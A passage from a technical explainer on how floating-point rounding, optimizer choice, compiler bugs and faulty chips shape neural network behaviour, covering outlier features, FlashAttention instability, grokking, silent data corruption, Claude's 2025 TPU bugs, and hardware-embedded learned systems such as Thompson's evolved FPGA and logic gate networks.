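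Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that rounding might be the reason. Suppose one feature has strength 256 and another has strength 1. If each has its own coordinate, BF16 stores the vector (256, 1) exactly. If both lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the vector is (180.3, 181.7). BF16 numbers of this size are 1 apart, so the chip stores (180, 182), which changes the small feature's strength from 1 to 1.41. A network that kept its large features in separate coordinates would avoid this error.

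To measure how special the coordinates are, Elhage and colleagues used *kurtosis*, which is high when a few values are far from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Here the xᵢ are the coordinates of one activation vector and x̄ is their mean. If features point in random directions, the coordinates look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single outlier makes a big difference. If 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. (A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence, because special coordinates can also happen to hold normally distributed values.)

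The team first replaced the model's normalisation step, which treats each coordinate slightly differently, with one that works the same way however the coordinates are rotated, but the outliers remained. They then rotated the finished model as described above. If the model had relied on separate coordinates to protect small features from rounding, its predictions should have become noticeably worse. The loss hardly changed, and it changed much less than it does between models trained from different random starting weights.

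That test covers only the finished model, so rounding could still have produced the outliers by affecting the gradients during training. The team therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, so the layers shared one set of coordinates that differed from the stream's. The other used a different rotation for every read and write.

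| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the layers' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | far above 3 | the same, as the coordinates are the same |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both rotated models learned as well as the ordinary one. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers appeared only in the coordinates that the layers used, not in the residual stream, where the model adds features together. They should have appeared in the residual stream if large features needed separate coordinates to keep rounding from damaging small ones. Elhage and colleagues call their case against rounding as the cause strong but not completely airtight.

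Their remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the weights. Adam changes each weight θᵢ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate, mᵢ is a running average of the weight's gradient, vᵢ is a running average of the gradient squared, and ε is a small constant. Every weight has its own denominator, so the choice of coordinates matters. Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Adam's first step has nearly the same size in both coordinates, so it goes in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step follows the gradient exactly, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the old coordinates. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

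This difference would exist even with perfect arithmetic, so if Adam causes the outliers, they come from a software choice and not from the chip.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) later tested this directly in *From Attention to Activation* by training GPT-2 models with several optimizers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also keeps a separate denominator for every weight, but only about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD model also predicted text worst, so outliers might simply come with better training. They therefore designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, computes Adam's averages in the rotated coordinates and rotates the resulting step back. Combined with a change to softmax that they made for a different reason, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse.

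*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also supports this explanation. It compares SGD and Adam on an image task where both learn at similar speeds, and SGD produces fewer outliers there too. It also reports fewer outliers with a larger ε, which makes sense because a large ε makes the denominators more alike.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, compared the optimizer's effect with that of tiny numerical errors. An attention head's scores depend only on the product of its query and key matrices, so rotating both leaves the model's function unchanged. Singh trained the original model alongside a rotated copy and a copy whose weights had been changed by about one part in ten million. After one step with Adam, the rotated copy had diverged from the original about 10,000 times as far as the slightly changed copy had. With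 gradient descent, the rotated copy diverged no more than tiny numerical differences would explain.

The outliers make it harder to store a model in few bits, even though the hardware didn't cause them. At 4 bits per weight, engineers must fit all the weights into very few levels, so a few huge values leave little precision for the rest. Kaul and colleagues found that a simple 4-bit conversion raised an ordinary model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 3,565. With their changes, the increase was 0.3.

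### A training run that explodes

Rounding caused a different problem, which puzzled developers for more than two years. When they trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16, the loss fell normally for several thousand steps and then suddenly exploded. Switching to either standard attention or FP32 prevented this.

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. They recorded the order of the training data from a failed run and reused it in every later run, so differences in the data couldn't affect the comparison. Then they changed one part of the computation at a time.

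| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text as one block instead of many | still explodes |
| Use FlashAttention only in layer 2 | still explodes |
| Use standard attention only in layer 2 | stable |
| Compute the correction term δ by another formula | stable |
| Compute the attention output O in FP32 | stable |
| Compute O in FP32 for only six heads | stable |
| Compute only the weighted sum of values in FP32 | stable |

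The top row is a control. Any change in rounding slightly alters training, so a run might avoid the explosion by luck. Removing the blocks also changes the rounding, but it didn't help.

The correction term δ belongs to the backward pass. Write dX for the gradient of X, meaning how strongly the loss responds to a small change in X. For one position in the text, leaving out a constant factor, the gradient of the score for position j is

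$$dS_j = P_j\,(dP_j-\delta), \qquad \delta = \sum_j P_j\,dP_j = \sum_i O_i\,dO_i$$

where the Pⱼ are the attention weights and the Oᵢ are the coordinates of the head's output. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change softmax, so the gradients of the scores must add up to zero. Subtracting δ ensures this. The two formulas for δ are equal in exact arithmetic because O is the average of the values weighted by P. FlashAttention uses the formula with O because it doesn't store P, but the O it uses has only BF16 precision.

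An error in δ affects the matrix W^Q that produces the queries. Qiu and Yao derive the resulting error in its gradient:

$$dW^Q_{\text{FP32}}-dW^Q_{\text{BF16}} = \alpha\sum_T\left(\delta_{\text{BF16}}-\delta_{\text{FP32}}\right)[T]\;(PK)[T]^{\mathsf T}X[T]$$

Here T runs over the positions in the text, X[T] is the layer's input at position T, (PK)[T] is the attention-weighted average of the keys, and α is the factor that scales the attention scores. Each term is a matrix multiplied by one number, the error in δ at that position.

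The matrices in layer 2 were very similar across tokens and training steps, and over about 100 steps before the loss exploded, the errors kept adding up to a positive number. Every step therefore pushed W^Q in nearly the same wrong direction. The terms would mostly have cancelled if either the matrices or the errors had varied randomly. Instead, W^Q stretched its inputs more and more, and the activations grew until the loss exploded.

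The errors were mostly positive because of how BF16 rounds a particular kind of sum. FlashAttention subtracts the largest score from every score, so the largest gets a provisional weight of exactly 1. If several scores tie for the largest, their values all enter the sum unchanged. In the coordinate that Qiu and Yao examined most closely, these values were mostly negative.

Two BF16 numbers with the same sign and exponent add up either to another BF16 number or to a point exactly halfway between two. Rounding halfway cases to the even neighbour would not bias the result on average, but the sum also contains many tiny negative terms from other positions, which push it just past the halfway point. In one example, the exact total is −4.70399, just past −4.703125, the midpoint between the BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. The chip therefore rounds to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the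 large values add up to a BF16 number, rounding removes only the tiny terms, so the error is positive but much smaller, and the total error is negative. The gradient dO also tended to be negative in such coordinates, so the product of dO and the error, which goes into δ, tended to be positive.

To test this explanation, Qiu and Yao kept BF16 and removed only the bias. Subtracting the same constant from all the scores doesn't change the result of softmax. If two scores tie at 4, FlashAttention normally subtracts 4 and gives both a provisional weight of 1. The repaired version detects the tie and subtracts 8, so both weights are e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. The values no longer enter the sum unchanged, and the rounding errors go in both directions. With this repair, the model trained stably for 600,000 steps. The repair also worked with another optimizer and in a larger GPT-2 model.

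The repair is better evidence than the FP32 runs because it isolates the bias in rounding. Higher precision reduces every rounding error at once, so the FP32 runs show that rounding matters but not which property of rounding is responsible. The repair also shows that explaining the failure requires looking at both the hardware and what the network learned, because the cause includes the rounding of BF16 sums, a layer whose keys and inputs are similar for many tokens, and heads whose scores often tie.

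The failure occurred on two NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910B, so it wasn't a defect in one kind of chip. It isn't clear how common the failure is. Qiu and Yao also found tied scores and similar matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but they don't claim that the model would fail in training. Their repair doesn't cover every problem with BF16 attention. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) traces a less visible failure late in training to the backward pass of FlashAttention-3. Rounding there breaks a conservation law of the gradient, and no change to the forward pass can prevent it. Restoring the law makes the final loss match that of FP32 attention, with 4.7% overhead.

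### When the correct answer stops producing a gradient

Rounding in the final softmax, which is used to compute the training loss, can stop a network from learning a general method after it has memorised its training examples.

Small networks trained on modular addition often memorise the training examples first and learn to solve new ones only much later, which researchers call *grokking*. Without *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, many never learn to solve new examples. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding is one reason for this failure.

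Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss further just by making all its scores larger. Let the margin m measure how far the correct answer's score is above all the others combined. The gradient for the correct answer is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}-1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

At m = 20, e⁻ᵐ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Adding a number that small to 1 in FP32 leaves 1 unchanged, so a program that uses the first expression gets 1 − 1 = 0. The correct answer no longer produces a gradient, but the wrong answers still do. In FP32, this happens at margins above about 16.6.

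Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when this collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped progress in much the same way. When they replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows more slowly, networks learned the general task without weight decay. But StableMax differs from softmax even in exact arithmetic, so this result alone doesn't separate the effect of rounding from that of changing the loss.

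Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied "slingshots", sudden jumps in the loss that recur late in training. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed these jumps to the optimizer. Liu and Cao's team removed them by computing the same loss function in 64 bits and leaving everything else in FP32.

Adam is also part of the explanation. While the correct answer's gradient is zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks, so the denominator in its update formula becomes tiny. If an example's margin then falls below the threshold, its gradient suddenly returns, and Adam divides it by that tiny number. Liu and colleagues measured steps about 50 times as large as earlier ones.

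*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides the cleanest test. It rewrites the loss so that its gradient is computed with the second expression above, which equals the first but never subtracts 1 from a number that has rounded to 1. At m = 20, this expression gives the correct value, about −2 × 10⁻⁹. The table shows average test accuracy on addition modulo 31, with weight decay.

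| Precision of the scores in the loss | Standard formula | Rewritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 93.3% | 100% |
| FP32 | 94.3% | 100% |
| 64-bit | 100% | 100% |

Adding precision and rewriting the formula both solve the problem, which is strong evidence that rounding causes it. The averages differ by only a few points, and individual runs varied about as much, but the difference was larger on another task. A network learning a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay reached 61% test accuracy before its margins hit the threshold, then fell to 23% after a jump in the loss. With the rewritten formula, it reached 85%.

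Barron and colleagues also tested StableMax on addition modulo 31. It reached 97.3% in FP32, but with margins in the thousands instead of about 18, so StableMax changes more than the rounding.

In some networks, jumps in the loss coincide with improvements in test accuracy. Barron and colleagues explain the improvements as a side effect of the jumps enlarging the weights, which makes later steps proportionally smaller, as lowering the learning rate would.

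Researchers have also found that networks trained on modular addition can learn to add numbers by rotating around a circle. Rounding in the loss can affect whether a network moves from memorising to a general method like this one, although you can't tell from test accuracy alone which method it learned. Large language models are less likely to have this problem because, according to Barron and colleagues, such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

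## Telling a hardware fault from a learned behaviour

Even a working chip makes rounding errors, but a defect in the chip or a bug in the software that drives it can cause other errors. A model can then give bad answers even though its weights are correct. Users can't easily tell such a fault from a quirk the model learned in training, and a researcher who looks for the cause in the network may find nothing.

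### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time.

One of the three bugs was a routing error unrelated to chips. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic gives no such figures for the other two bugs, which both involved TPUs.

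On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

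The remaining bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions. Engineers had already noticed in December 2024 that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had converted some operations to FP32 to make them faster, so two operations could identify different tokens as the most probable. Suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.501 in FP32, and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. BF16 rounds 0.501 to 0.5, so the second operation drops the most probable token.

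Anthropic first worked around the mismatch in precision, then fixed it in late August 2025 and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another problem. To save time, the TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, and only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It switched to an exact method.

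The compiler bug was hard to find because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Three bugs were causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation.

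None of these chips was defective, but their instructions or settings were wrong. Something similar happened to ChatGPT in February 2024, when it produced nonsense for several hours. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), kernels had returned incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

The symptom alone doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex also sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence, in one case to Korean. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, attributes this to a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose, and estimates that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Other oddities are learned. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards increasingly mentioned goblins in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to incentives that shaped the models' behaviour,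 so moving the models to another chip wouldn't have removed it.

### Chips that miscalculate

Some chips return wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Memory usually has error-correcting codes, which store extra bits to detect and repair mistakes, but these codes can't detect mistakes in arithmetic. Meta (2025) reports that such faults depend on the data, the voltage, the clock frequency, the temperature and the chip's age, and may appear only after months of use.

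These faults are rare on any one chip but not in a large cluster. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

The damage a wrong bit does depends on its position. BF16 stores 0.5 as 2⁻¹, so the exponent bits hold 127 − 1 = 126 and the fraction bits are all 0.

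| Bit flipped | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01111110 | 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | 01111110 | 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 11111110 | 0000000 | 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 00111110 | 0000000 | 2⁻⁶⁵, or about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 01111111 | 0000000 | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 01111110 | 1000000 | 0.75 |
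| Lowest fraction bit | 01111110 | 0000001 | about 0.504 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for bit flips in the exponent. With its bits numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount. The highest bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, so flipping it in such a number produces a huge number or one of the format's special values.

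In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested the bit positions separately. They trained a small language model for 1,000 steps while repeatedly flipping one chosen bit in the inputs to some of its matrix multiplications. Flipping any of the three highest exponent bits led to NaN ("not a number", the format's marker for an undefined result). Flipping either of the next two raised the loss. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit made no noticeable difference, presumably because each affected product is one of many in a sum. The flips were much more frequent than real faults, so the experiment is a stress test and doesn't estimate the usual damage.

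### Training on faulty machines

Real faults may not behave like the bit flips that researchers choose. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with 15 healthy ones. They fixed the order of all operations so that the healthy machines produced identical results, bit for bit, and any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its fault.

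The team first compared the machines after every attention module and MLP, each time overwriting the faulty machine's results with the healthy ones so that errors couldn't build up. Three faulty machines made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values in its attention outputs wrong, but all except two got fewer than 1 in 60,000 wrong. Some errors were over 100 times as large as the correct values. The team then let errors build up within each training step and corrected the weights only at the end of the step. The resulting gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

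When Ma and colleagues stopped correcting errors, the loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to that on the healthy ones, but their weights drifted steadily apart. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the faults mainly push training onto a different path, and that the drift after that depends more on the shape of the loss surface than on the faults.

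The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy machines, and their answers differed from those models' answers no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for one task, and the resulting model's accuracy was zero, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's model.

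Errors that barely change the loss when they occur can do more lasting harm than errors that make it jump. Xia and colleagues flipped random bits in the outputs of different parts of two small language models during training. Errors in the values or the MLPs made the loss jump, but the effect faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training. Softmax limits how much a wrong attention score can change the output, but the shifted attention still affects how training adjusts the weights.

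### Narrowing down the cause

To find the source of a malfunction, a researcher first has to save everything the run depended on, including the weights, the exact input tokens, the rest of the batch and any random numbers used for sampling. They can then change one thing at a time. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that does much of this automatically for training runs.

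The first test is to repeat the run on another chip of the same type, with the same kernels. Two healthy chips should agree exactly, since ordinary variation comes from differences in the order of addition. If the malfunction returns with the same bits, a defective chip is very unlikely to be the cause. If it doesn't return, the first machine may be at fault, but one clean run is weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues describe a job that engineers restarted repeatedly from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then spiked again at different steps.

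If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 300 runs for a fault that appears in 1% of them. The defective GPUs at ByteDance ranged from failing every time to failing once in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed over 60% of them, partly because many failed only on particular operations and values. After Lei and colleagues restarted one faulty GPU, it passed every test, but the fault returned a month later.

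It also helps to try a different type of chip, which usually means a different compiler and different kernels. If the malfunction occurs on every TPU but never on a GPU or CPU, the compiler, kernels or settings for TPUs are the likely cause.

The next step is to repeat the run at higher precision. If the malfunction persists, rounding probably isn't the cause. If it disappears, the cause may be rounding or a bug in the BF16 kernel, since FP32 uses a different kernel. A cleaner test is to stay in BF16 and change only how the chip computes the same formula, as in the investigation of the FlashAttention training failure. Changing precision also requires a chip known to be healthy, because a defect can affect one format and not another. When Zheng and colleagues tested four defective GPUs in several formats, all four multiplied matrices correctly in BF16, but three made mistakes in FP32.

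Finally, a researcher can compare the activations of a good run and a bad run layer by layer and look for the *first* difference. The largest difference may be far from the fault, because an early error changes everything after it. If an operation has the same inputs in both runs but different outputs, the fault entered there. This works best on chips of the same type. Between different types, rounding makes nearly all activations differ slightly, so the researcher has to choose a threshold that balances false alarms against missed faults. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids this choice for models that compute with integers, because integer sums are exact.

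Recording activations can make a fault disappear. One machine that Ma and colleagues tested made errors at every training step when they compared only gradients, but hardly any when they stopped to compare each module. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they added detailed recording. Their system therefore starts by comparing short fingerprints of the data that chips send each other, which slows training by less than 4%. It then checks every layer, but only in the group of chips where the fingerprints disagree.

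| Outcome | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The malfunction recurs on every type of chip and at higher precision | Learned behaviour, or a bug in code that all the runs share |
| It recurs on only one type of chip | Compiler, kernels or settings for that chip |
| It recurs on only one machine, perhaps not every time | Defective hardware |
| It disappears at higher precision on healthy chips | Rounding, or a bug in the low-precision kernel |
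| All activations and final scores match, but the chosen tokens differ | The code that selects tokens |

These are only the most likely causes. At ByteDance, a bug in the training software wrote data to the wrong place in memory and set off the same alarm as a faulty chip would.

Comparing many incidents may help explain a malfunction that nobody can reproduce. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in a data service at OpenAI. Engineers had ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then sorted a year of crash records automatically and found two problems. One was an 18-year-old bug in a software library. The other came from a single physical machine. That machine never failed in weeks of stress tests, but the second type of crash stopped once the engineers took it out of service.

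### What a circuit can't tell you

A researcher studying a malfunction on one machine might find a feature that leads to the wrong token and remove the error by patching that feature. The feature clearly contributes to the error, but a faulty chip could have produced its value.

In the earlier example with h = (3, 1), the "Marta" feature had a strength of 2.6. If a fault flips the third-lowest exponent bit of the 3, the 3 becomes 48 and the feature's strength rises to 0.6 × 48 + 0.8 × 1 = 29.6. A later attention head that reads this feature will respond as though the preceding token had very clearly been "Marta". Patching the strength back to 2.6 may well restore the right answer, just as it would if the network had learned to overreact to some word in the prompt. The patch therefore shows how the error travels through the network, but not whether it began with a hardware fault or a learned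 behaviour.

The answer can also be wrong even when the circuit is entirely correct. When the TPUs' approximate method dropped the most probable token, the network had already computed its scores, so someone looking for strange features would have found none.

A fault during training is harder still to trace, because its effects become part of the weights. Every healthy chip will then reproduce any behaviour the fault caused, and all the tests above will correctly show that the behaviour comes from the network. Finding out whether a faulty chip caused it would require repeating the training on healthy machines, with the same data in the same order, from a checkpoint saved before the fault.

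## Learned systems built directly into hardware

A GPU can run any network because it wasn't designed for a particular one. A library, a compiler, kernels and a schedule that reuses the same arithmetic units sit between the weights and the transistors, which makes the network level harder to link to the hardware level. Some learned systems lack most of these layers. In some, training determines the wiring of an electronic circuit. In others, every trained weight has its own permanent place on the chip. The two levels might be easier to link in such systems.

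### An electronic circuit that nobody designed

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to configure part of a chip until it could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of cells whose functions and connections depend on bits that software writes into the chip's memory. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs and pass signals between its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid, and configuring that corner takes 1,800 bits.

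Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. A clock would have made it easy, because the chip could have timed the input's pulses. The cells respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, at least 20,000 times as long.

The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound (five of each tone, in random order) and measured the output. The score was

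$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, and S₁ and S₁₀ are the bursts at 1 kHz and 10 kHz. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a design that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen with a preference for high scores. The algorithm usually recombined two parents' strings and then flipped 2.7 bits on average.

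After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed. Earlier generations had produced waveforms that Thompson thought a digital designer would find absurd. Some included ripples faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, at a voltage slightly below the normal level for 1. Gates behave like logic only if the designer follows certain rules, such as letting feedback loops act only when a clock ticks. The score depended only on whether the output voltage was right, so breaking those rules carried no penalty.

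### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the wires back from the output ruled out about half of them, which had no path to it. Next, a program picked cells at random and held each one's output at 0 or 1, keeping the change only if the score didn't fall. This is the same idea as ablation in a neural network. Thompson could not hold the outputs of the remaining 32 cells constant without lowering the score.

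Some of those 32 cells had already been ruled out based on the wiring. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

A causal model built from the wiring would therefore wrongly predict that an intervention on these cells does nothing.

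The test also had a weakness that applies to ablation in general. Fixing certain cells in one corner had effects too small for the program to detect, but fixing all of them together had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to finish the search by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The design also depended on temperature. At about 31 °C, close to the average during the experiment, the output was steady at 5 volts for tones above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted these frequency limits, and at each extreme the output was no longer steady for one of the two original tones. An ordinary digital chip gives the same results at any temperature within its operating range.

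Performance also depended on where the design was placed on the chip. When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into another region, the score fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Because the same bits performed differently in the two regions, they can't have fully described what the algorithm had found.

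### What the later analysis explained

Thompson later returned to the design with Paul Layzell. They assumed for the moment that the cells were ordinary logic gates, drew the corresponding diagram and divided it into three parts.

The diagram was useful, but it made the design look more mysterious. A high input forces certain gates to a fixed output, which breaks the feedback loops in the first two parts. All the gates in those parts settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay constant until the input falls. The third part, which produces the output, also stays constant during this time. Nothing changes in the logic that could measure the length of the pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects whether the pulse lasted 500 microseconds, as it does for the low tone, or 50, as it does for the high one.

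Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity and found none. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse, and a detector they built from two cells to catch extremely short signals never went off. A simulation of the design failed to do the task, and so did a copy made from separate small chips.

They also went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. It had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which hadn't responded. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored, so the logic gates couldn't explain why one design worked and the other didn't.

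The analysis did explain how the design uses the information after obtaining it. When the pulse ends, the first part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this step in simulation. This mechanism also explains why the unconnected cells affect the circuit, since they lie beside or on the route of signals whose timing is critical. Changing the delays of those signals in the simulation had much the same effect as disturbing the cells.

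The researchers never found out what stores the length of the pulse, but they guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. Their partial explanation still showed that the design is very unlikely to work for weeks and then suddenly fail because of its own dynamics, since the gates return to the same state in every cycle.

The manufacturer later discontinued this kind of FPGA, and few other FPGAs had public documentation of their configuration bits. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a newer model whose configuration format others had reverse-engineered. They loaded one simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, where it ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to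 three others. It produced no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the oscillator recovered when the chip cooled.

This confirms that evolved designs can depend on a particular chip and its temperature. It doesn't replicate the tone experiment, which Whitley and colleagues were still trying to recreate when they wrote.

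### Networks made of logic gates

The physics of the hardware made Thompson's design hard to explain because nothing prevented the design from depending on it. In a logic gate network, training can choose only among logical functions. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train such networks by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks.

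Every neuron in these networks is a gate with two inputs. The wiring between gates is random and never changes, so training only chooses what each gate does. Two binary inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates.

Gradient descent works by changing quantities gradually, but bits and choices of gate are discrete. Petersen and colleagues therefore replace each gate's two input bits with numbers a and b between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probabilities that two independent inputs are 1. The probability that the gate outputs 1 is then a smooth function of a and b.

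| Gate | Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Formula during training |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ab |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | a + b − ab |
| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | a + b − 2ab |
| NAND | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 − ab |
| First input, unchanged | 0, 0, 1, 1 | a |

To make the choice of gate gradual as well, each neuron has sixteen adjustable numbers z₁ to z₁₆. Softmax turns them into probabilities pᵢ, and the neuron's output y is the average of all sixteen gates:

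$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i\,f_i(a,b), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(f_i(a,b) - y\right)$$

The second equation shows how training chooses among the gates. If a higher output would reduce the loss, gradient descent raises zᵢ for every gate whose output is above the current average and lowers it for the rest.

Suppose a neuron should learn to compute XOR and starts with all sixteen gates equally probable. For any pair of binary inputs, eight gates output 1 and eight output 0, so the neuron's output y is ½. XOR is right for all four possible pairs, so its number goes up four times. OR is wrong for the pair 11, so its number goes up three times and down once. XOR's number ends up higher than every other gate's.

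After training, each neuron keeps only its most probable gate, which can change its output. For example, a neuron that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0 during training, but 0 afterwards. The assumption of independence can also fail. XOR of a signal with itself is always 0, but the formula gives ½ if a and b are both ½. A network could thus learn to depend on in-between values that its final version doesn't have. However, Petersen and colleagues found that most neurons settled on one gate, and that keeping only the most probable gates reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) also reports that the probabilities typically converge to a single gate.

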